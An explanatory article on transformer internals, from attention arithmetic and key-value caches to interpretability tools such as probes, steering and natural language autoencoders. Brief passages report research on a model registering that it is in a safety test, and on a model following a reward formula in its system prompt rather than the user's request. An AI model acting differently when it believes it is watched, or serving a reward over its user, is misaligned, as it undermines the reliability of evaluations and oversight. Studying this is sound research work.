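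In text from a Markov chain, the statistical connection between two words eventually fades exponentially with the distance between them, for instance by half every hundred words. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov measured how similar in meaning words were at different distances in long books, including *Don Quixote* and *War and Peace*. In all but one of the texts, the similarity followed a power law, which declines more slowly, for instance by half every time the distance doubles. They conclude that models with Markov behaviour may be limited on long texts.

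The mathematics allows such a limit to be extremely distant, however. Zekri and colleagues prove that as a model keeps writing, its probabilities approach a fixed long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. After n tokens, the remaining difference is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete context lengths written so far, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full context to any other in K steps. Until the model has written two full context lengths, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For a model with a million-token context, the formula therefore sets no limit during the first two million tokens. Even after that, ε is so small for a real model that the bound hardly falls. A model may still use a long context poorly, but that would be due to its network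 or training and wouldn't follow from the equivalence.

The equivalence also doesn't show whether models plan. A network that chooses a rhyme before writing the line and one that finds a rhyme only at the end are both Markov chains over contexts, and if they gave the same probabilities, they would be the same chain.

### How closely transformers resemble n-gram models

People who call a language model a Markov chain may be making the stronger claim that it works like an n-gram model and mostly reproduces which words tend to follow which. Whether this is true depends on what the network learns.

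Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives exactly the same probability to every text. One of their constructions uses n−1 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current position. Each head copies one of the previous n−1 tokens, so three heads are enough for a 4-gram model. The proof requires heads that can ignore irrelevant tokens completely. Heads in most real transformers give every earlier token at least a little weight, and Svete and Cotterell left that case for later work. They also prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

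In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers can learn n-gram models through training. They created random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 strings from each, and trained transformers on the strings. They also estimated the probabilities by counting, with several kinds of smoothing. Some of the n-gram models had arbitrary probabilities for each history, while others used a shared formula, so similar histories led to similar predictions. The table gives the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true and learned probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

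| Random model | Best counting method | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 8 symbols, arbitrary probabilities | 3.04 | 67.06 |
| n = 6, 8 symbols, shared formula | 2.36 | 4.63 |
| n = 12, 64 symbols, shared formula | 58.17 | 14.73 |

With n = 6 and eight symbols, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 full-length histories, few enough for counting to work well whether or not the histories have anything in common. The transformer did very badly when they had nothing in common. With n = 12 and 64 symbols, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ histories. Almost none appear in the training strings, so counting fails, but the transformer can still use what it learned from similar histories. (A simpler neural network that used exactly the previous n−1 symbols did even better, at 7.71.) Transformers are therefore poor at memorizing an arbitrary Markov chain but much better at learning one with regularities, and human language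 has many regularities.

On real text, transformers do pick up n-gram statistics, especially early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of pretraining. The models included transformers, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which also isn't a transformer. All of them went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer n-grams, and as they moved closer to the longer n-grams they moved away from the shorter ones. Larger models moved further away. (Models can also pick up n-gram statistics from the prompt itself.)

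Michaelov and colleagues also found that three simple quantities could account for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. These were the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to the words before it. This is probably the best evidence for the stronger claim, but the test words came from isolated sentences, so the experiment couldn't detect whether a model would use something like the first message about Biscuit. A close match also doesn't show that the network calculates its probabilities from those three quantities.

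*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched trained transformers for the weights that are necessary and sufficient to make bigram predictions. In GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the predictions of these weights alone had a correlation of 0.986 with those of a real bigram model, compared with 0.583 for the complete network. GPT-2 large thus contains something very close to a bigram model, but the rest of the network often overrides predictions based on the last word alone.

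## How a transformer turns a conversation into its next token

A transformer calculates its next-token probabilities in many layers, and one run through all of them is called a forward pass. In the Biscuit conversation, the transformer has to use the word "dog", which comes 20 tokens before the reply, to make "coat" likely.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. One half of the network processed the original sentence, and the other half generated the translation. Many of today's language models keep only the generating half, which also processes the prompt.

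### One sequence with role markers

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, although a chat window shows separate messages. Software joins the messages using a pattern called the model's chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* compares two models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

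OpenAI (2025) published the template for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. In this template, the user's first message looks like this:

| Piece | Token number |
|---|---|
| Marker that starts a message | 200006 |
| The role, "user" | an ordinary token |
| Marker that starts the content | 200008 |
| "My dog Biscuit hates the rain." | ordinary tokens |
| Marker that ends the message | 200007 |

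Any instructions from the developer come before this message, and the rest of the conversation comes after it in much the same format. The sequence ends with another start marker and the word "assistant", so the natural continuation is a reply. Hugging Face warns that without this ending, a model may continue the user's message instead. For example, after "What should I buy him?" it might add "He's a small spaniel". In gpt-oss, token number 200002 ends the reply.

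The gpt-oss models distinguish five roles. To settle conflicts between instructions, OpenAI ranks the roles with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. ELIZA also had ranks, but those were numbers that the program compared directly. A language model must learn in training to follow the ranking. Its layers process a role marker like any other token, so nothing in the design forces the model to put the developer's instructions first.

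### From tokens to vectors

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers per token, and large models can use tens of thousands. At this point, "him" has the same vector in every conversation.

The model must also account for the order of the tokens. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each token's vector, built from sine and cosine waves, with a different pattern for each position. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses a newer method in the models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Before comparing two tokens, the network rotates part of each token's vector by an angle that depends on the token's position. Only the difference between the angles affects the comparison, so tokens 3 and 10 relate to each other in the same way as tokens 103 and 110.

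Every position has its own vector throughout the forward pass. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it, calculates something from it, and adds the result back. A standard layer does this twice:

h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Here h is the vector as it enters the layer. The final vector is the original one plus everything the layers have added. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite. These vectors and the other numbers the network calculates along the way are called its activations.

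Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict only from the current token, so it could at best match a bigram model. The network needs attention to use "dog" when predicting a word 20 tokens later.

### Attention

Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, producing three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The better a position's query matches the key of an earlier position, the more of that earlier position's value the head copies. The formula is:

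Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, one per row, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which you get by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Before softmax, a causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

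Suppose a head has d = 4 and the text contains only the tokens "Biscuit", "buy" and "him". All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| buy | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| him | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first number in each value stands for "dog" and the second for "purchase". Real vectors are rarely this easy to interpret. In the full conversation, "dog" comes just before "Biscuit", so an earlier layer could have copied "dog" to the position of "Biscuit".

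For "him", the head calculates:

1. The dot products of its query with the three keys are 5, 0 and 1.
2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 2.5, 0 and 0.5.
3. Raising e to these powers gives 12.18, 1 and 1.65, which total 14.83. The weights are therefore 0.82, 0.07 and 0.11.
4. The weighted sum of the values is 0.82 × (4, 0) + 0.07 × (0, 4) + 0.11 × (0, 0), or about (3.3, 0.3).

Another learned matrix converts this result to the full length of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the vector for "him". That vector now contains the information that "him" is a dog. The complete set of weights is:

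| Position | Weight on "Biscuit" | Weight on "buy" | Weight on "him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| buy | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
| him | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The zeros come from the mask. Without it, "buy" would give "him" as much weight as it gives itself, because its query matches both keys equally well.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without this division, "Biscuit" would have a weight of 0.98 in the last row. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these would put nearly all the weight on one token and make the network hard to train.

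An attention head's learned matrices stay the same in every conversation, but the head uses them to calculate new attention weights for each context. The same head could therefore link "him" to a nephew in one conversation and to a dog in another. In the DOCTOR script, by contrast, "name" always outranked "my".

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with its own matrices, so different heads can copy different information to the same position. Because softmax weights add up to 1, a standard head has to copy something even when nothing in the context is relevant. DeepSeek-V4 avoids this by adding a learned term to the total that softmax divides by, so a head's weights can add up to almost zero.

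Even a single attention layer can do more than an n-gram model. Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers combine a bigram model with "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "A … B C" with a gap of any length. The bigram model built from four sentences always gave the highest probability to "watch" after "a". A skip-trigram such as "dog … a coat" could make "coat" more likely, however far back "dog" was. Researchers have since found more complicated arrangements of heads that work together across layers.

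### Feed-forward layers

After attention, a feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position. It doesn't use any other position, so it can only work with what attention has already brought there. Vaswani and colleagues used this formula:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The vector x is the input, and the matrices W and the vectors b are learned. The first matrix expands the 512 numbers to 2,048. The max function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix converts the result back to 512 numbers.

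The zeros let the network detect combinations. Suppose one head has added 3.3 of "dog" to a position and another has added 2.5 of "rain". One of the 2,048 numbers might be max(0, dog + rain − 4), which is 1.8 when both are present and zero when only one is. The second matrix could use this number to add "waterproof" to the vector. People had to write a rule for each combination of findings in MYCIN, whereas a transformer learns such combinations in training.

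Many recent models have multiple feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its matrices and vectors) but uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

### From scores to a chosen token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These scores are computed only from the last position's vector, so the information that Biscuit is a dog has to reach that position. A head in a later layer might copy the information from "Biscuit", or from "him", where an earlier head has already put it.

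Before the random draw, developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature T and then applies softmax. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the reply so far is "A" and only four continuations are possible.

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
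| waterproof | 3 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| raincoat | 2 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| towel | 1 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| watch | 0 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

A low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one evens out the probabilities, but neither changes the tokens' ranking. By convention, a temperature of zero means always choosing the most likely token.

Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software adds up the tokens' probabilities, starting with the most likely, and stops as soon as the total reaches p. It discards the tokens it has not counted and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, it keeps "waterproof" and "raincoat", whose total is 0.881, and rescales them to 0.731 and 0.269. At T = 2, the first two tokens total only 0.731, so it keeps "towel" as well.

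Suppose the draw picks "towel". The draw happens outside the network, so even if the network's computation had favored continuing with "A waterproof coat", the next forward pass has to continue from "A towel".

### What carries over to the next token

For each position, the software keeps the keys and values that every head in every layer has already calculated in a key-value cache, so the next forward pass doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. When the model processes "towel", it calculates vectors for that one position, and each head compares the new query with the keys in the cache.

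This works because the causal mask makes the vectors at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding "towel" therefore can't change what the network calculated for "Biscuit". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the same fact, which means that a change to the residual stream at one position can affect the outputs at that position and later ones, but not earlier ones.

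Later forward passes can therefore use more than the text itself. For example, the cached values for "him" may contain the information that Biscuit is a dog, which isn't clear from the word alone. Researchers who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply" found internal representations of "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. A plan for the end of a sentence could be available to later tokens in the same way. It takes further experiments to find out whether the model uses such information.

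A layer can use information from earlier positions only if earlier layers computed it. Suppose that, at the position of "him", layer 50 computes that the present should be waterproof. At later positions, layer 51 can use that result, but layer 10 can't. But if the model writes "waterproof" in its reply, the word enters at the first layer of the next forward pass, so every layer can use it. This is one reason writing out intermediate steps can help a model.

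The model can't revise the keys and values already in its cache. In "An umbrella. Wait, a dog can't hold an umbrella", those for the first "umbrella" stay the same after the correction. When the model processes later tokens, its attention heads can give that position little weight, and the later positions can store new information. If a user edits an early message, the software has to recalculate the keys and values from the first edited token onwards.

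### Two common mistakes about memory

A transformer can use the results of its calculations at all earlier positions when it chooses each new token. People often mistakenly think that it starts afresh each time with only the words so far, which would force it to remake any plan for every word.

If the software deletes the cache and processes the same tokens again, it gets the same keys and values, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model therefore has nowhere to store information that doesn't follow from the text and its weights.

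Using a model doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't retain past conversations. If the user opens a new chat tomorrow and types "What should I buy him?", the model has no information about Biscuit unless some software supplies it. A chat product can appear to remember by saving notes about a user and adding them to the context of later conversations.

DeepSeek can keep a cache on disk and reuse it when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens. This saves time but doesn't change the model's answer.

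Some of the model's own text may also be missing from the next turn. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI tells developers to remove that reasoning from the history once the model has given its final answer. Suppose the model considered a towel, rejected it, and recommended a coat. If the user then asks, "Why not a towel?", the context contains the recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. The model has to produce an explanation without being able to check what it wrote. (The reasoning stays in the context while the model is still using tools, such as a weather service, to work out its answer.)

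### Recent changes to attention

Standard attention takes a lot of computation and memory for long texts. In a text of n tokens, each head compares n(n + 1)/2 pairs, which is about 500 billion for a million tokens. The cache also grows with every token. In a common design, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers. With 60 layers and two bytes per number, a million tokens would take up about 246 gigabytes. DeepSeek reports that its V4 models need about 2% as much space as this common design, or roughly 5 gigabytes in this example.

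Most ways of reducing the computation attention requires also limit what a layer can read. The simplest is sliding-window attention, in which each position reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. Each layer can pass information forward by up to one window, so information from further back can still arrive in stages. With a window of 128 tokens, a fact from 1,000 tokens back would need at least eight layers to reach the current position. Google's Gemma 3 alternates between sliding-window layers and layers that read the whole context, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026).

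Sparse attention can reach much further back, but each position reads only a selection of the earlier text. One type of layer in DeepSeek-V4 works as follows:

1. It merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one.
2. A quick scoring step compares the current position with all the merged entries.
3. The main attention step reads only the highest-scoring entries, together with a window of recent tokens that the layer hasn't merged.

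An entry that isn't selected has no direct effect in that layer. DeepSeek-V4 alternates these layers with others that merge far more tokens into each entry but read all the entries. Some newer models reuse one layer's selection in later layers, so if the selection leaves out "dog", several layers in a row may not read it.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers, called a state, which the layer updates after every token. This makes it similar to the recurrent networks that came before transformers. *SWGDN* (2026) gives the update rule for one widely used version, Gated DeltaNet:

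Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here S is the state, and k and v are the new token's key and value. The number α controls how much of the old state remains, and β controls how strongly the new token corrects it. Suppose the state returns 4 for a key of length 1, and a new token has the same key but a value of 1. With α = 0.9, the layer first reduces the 4 to 3.6. With β = 0.5, it then moves the result halfway towards 1, to 2.3.

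In these layers, later tokens change what the model has stored about earlier ones, which never happens in a key-value cache. The old values can't be recovered from the state alone, because 2.3 could have come from many combinations of old and new values. A related method, Kimi Delta Attention, lets some parts of the state fade more slowly than others, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. Even so, this kind of layer can't look up a particular earlier token.

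Developers therefore usually combine linear layers with full-attention layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that the full-attention layers preserve a model's ability to retrieve information from a long context, while the linear layers make it more efficient to run. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a non-exhaustive survey of publicly documented models, shows a clear trend towards mixing different types of attention or memory. None of the six models from 2022 and 2023 did this, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026.

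Tan and colleagues also compared 11 of the strongest models with downloadable weights, as of September 2026:

| Model | Attention layers |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Full attention throughout |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 60 sliding-window, 10 full |
| Kimi K3 | Three linear for each full |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Three linear for each sparse |

All 11 had at least some layers that retrieve information from stored entries for earlier text. In K2-Horizon, every layer can read the entry for "dog" directly. In Kimi K3, about a quarter of the layers can, and the rest have only what remains of it in their state. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, even the layers that store separate entries read "dog" only if they select it. However, a model may not use a token even if it can read it.

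## Methods for finding out what a model computes

A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. If researchers find the concept "dog" in a model's activations at the word "him", they still don't know whether the model uses it to choose "coat". To find out, they have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could correctly predict from the activations at "4" that the model will output "10" three steps later. But the model only has to add 2 to the latest number each time, so it can produce the sequence without planning ahead.

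### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information out of activations. Researchers train it on activations from many texts, each with a label, such as whether "him" refers to a dog. It then predicts the label for new texts. A linear probe uses this formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new texts, the information can be decoded from the activations.

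Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are both 1 when "him" refers to a dog and 0 otherwise, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe that reads the second number would be right every time, even though changing that number would never change the reply.

Hanna and Ameisen found a real case like this. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the activations at the prompt's last token which of four common animals the model would write. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. An earlier study had treated similar results as evidence of planning.

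### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see what the model writes. In the Biscuit conversation, they could run a second version with "nephew" in place of "dog" and copy its activation at "him" into the original run. If the model then recommended an umbrella instead of a dog coat, something in that activation must affect the recommendation, but patching the whole activation doesn't show which part.

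Hanna and Ameisen paired each story prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied the last token's activations in every layer from the second prompt into the first. The model wrote the second prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually kept its original animal. The activations that predicted the animal therefore had little effect on which animal the model wrote. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models planned the animal, partly because the words before it were so generic. For example, the model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

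But the patch left the earlier tokens unchanged, so the model could still have used them to arrive at its original animal. A failed patch is evidence only about the positions and layers researchers patched, so the cause may be somewhere else.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. A common way to get the vector is to collect activations from prompts that involve a concept and from similar prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

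v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the steering vector is applied. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for prompts about dogs and (1, 2) for prompts about nephews. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). With α = 1, adding it to the average nephew activation gives (3, 1), the average dog activation. With α = 5, the result is (11, −3), which is unlike the activations in either group.

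Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this kind of vector on Claude Opus 4.6. To make it, they subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a matching prompt stating that the model was being tested. They limited its strength to about a tenth of an activation's typical size because this generally kept the text coherent. In three of nine safety tests, steering away from the concept of being tested made the model less likely to write that it was being tested. In the other six, it hardly ever wrote this even without steering.

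A successful steering experiment shows that the vector can change the output. It doesn't show that the model uses the same vector without steering, because steering may push the model into states it never otherwise enters. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, points out that besides the intended concept, the vector can include any other difference between the two sets of prompts. If the dog prompts were all about rain, for example, the "dog" vector would partly represent rain.

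### Sparse features and transcoders

Transcoders let researchers find concepts they weren't looking for, whereas probes and steering vectors require them to choose a concept in advance. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers. It takes the layer's input h and produces an approximation ŷ of the layer's output:

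z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ŷ = W₂z + b₂

The function f is often the same max function that feed-forward layers use. Each number in z is the strength of one feature. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the layer's output and for keeping most of the numbers in z at zero. The Qwen 3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer, and only a few are active on any token.

To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens it makes more likely. These labels can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

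### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features affect one another and the next token on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to every later layer as well as their own. On a small 18-layer model, this replacement had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original found very easy or got wrong.)

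For each prompt they study, they add "error nodes" to make up the remaining difference. They also hold the attention weights fixed at the values from the original model. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

effect = (strength of the source feature) × (weight of the connection)

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5. It contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the input of "say Austin". If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.8, the total input is 2.3.

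*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested this one by suppressing the "Texas" features in Claude itself and activating "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude's representation of the state affects its choice of capital.

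Such interventions are often strong. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, although these features are never negative in normal use. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied some features by 5 or 7 and others by −3. In some experiments, they also changed the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison. Setting random features to zero occasionally made the model worse, but multiplying them didn't improve it. The improvements from multiplying the chosen features are therefore less likely to have come from the size of the change alone.

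Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. On unusual inputs, error nodes, which nobody can interpret, can take up most of the graph.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also doesn't explain why a head read one token instead of another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally".

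*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly solved this problem by splitting each query and key into features and calculating how much each pair of features added to the attention score. Some of the heads that read "Sally" were responding to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from those heads' keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". The method doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens.

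The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they kept the remaining heads from reacting to the change, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect the other heads had been compensating for the changed ones. An intervention can therefore fail even when it removes something the model normally uses.

A transcoder may also match a layer's output by a different method from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a toy model whose workings were already known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same result. In the Dallas example, this would be like showing separate paths from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" when the model had computed "Texas" first. The training penalty that keeps most features at zero can encourage this error.

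### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor takes only the description and tries to recover the activation. They train both to minimize the reconstruction loss:

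L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations. Dividing it by the activations' variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the fraction of variance explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Both copies of the model were first trained on summaries written by Claude, because without this step the descriptions could turn into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use.

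The descriptions can suggest explanations that researchers would not have thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

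Researchers can also edit a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and use the difference as a steering vector. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The original behavior was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

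The main weakness of these autoencoders is that their descriptions include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. For all four, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. Even so, another language model, given only the descriptions, could pick the real continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

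Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis. The wrong name could still help the reconstructor, because it indicates that the text is about someone's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims and bad writing became more common in the descriptions as reconstruction improved.

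Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims near the end of training. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior. A description is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test by other means. Generating descriptions also takes a lot of computation, at about 500 tokens of text for each activation.

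### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it as an improvement on the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer. The logit lens often produces nonsense for earlier layers because those layers represent information differently from the last layer.

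A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes very slightly. The researchers calculated the effect of activations at each layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same token position and all later ones, and averaged it over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ is the position where its effect appears. If raising one number by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.04 in one context, by 0.02 in another and not at all in a third, the effects per unit are 4, 2 and 0, and their average is 2. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual scoring step, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

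*J-Space* demonstrates this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top word in layers 22 to 24 was "Spiders", which isn't in the prompt.

Unlike a probe, the lens is based on cause and effect, but it measures an average over other texts, so researchers still have to intervene to learn whether the model uses a concept on a particular prompt. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. In a larger set of tests, which included swapping "France" for "China" in questions about capitals and languages, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

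The lens covers only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. To get around this limit, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes calculating a direction for a whole phrase and comparing it with the activation. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A list with "dog", "rain" and "hates" would be the same whether the dog or the user hated the rain. The results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

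*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports a replication of the main findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. These errors probably matter more in interventions than in reading, because removing an inexact direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs other information. The reviewer also notes that the lens finds the variables in a computation, such as "spider", but reveals little about how the model calculated them.

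## How a model finds what it needs in the conversation

To answer "What should I buy him?", a model has to link "him" to Biscuit, find what the user wrote about Biscuit, and combine that with what it learned in training about dogs and rain. Researchers have traced simpler versions of these steps in real networks. In the simplest, the model repeats the word that followed the current word earlier in the text.

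### Induction heads

Suppose the dog's surname is Fenwick and the text so far is "Biscuit Fenwick hates rain. Biscuit". A likely next word is "Fenwick", even if those two words never appeared together in the training text. An attention head known as an induction head can make this prediction because it continues sequences of the form "A B … A" with "B", whatever A and B are.

As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head, a previous-token head, adds information about the preceding token to every position:

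| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biscuit | (nothing comes before) |
| 2 | Fenwick | "comes after Biscuit" |
| 3 | hates | "comes after Fenwick" |
| 4 | rain | "comes after hates" |
| 5 | (full stop) | "comes after rain" |
| 6 | Biscuit | "comes after a full stop" |

The induction head then does the following at position 6:

1. Its query, calculated from "Biscuit", matches keys that contain "comes after Biscuit".
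2. Position 2 has such a key, so the head gives that position most of its weight.
3. The head copies "Fenwick" from position 2, which raises the logit of "Fenwick".

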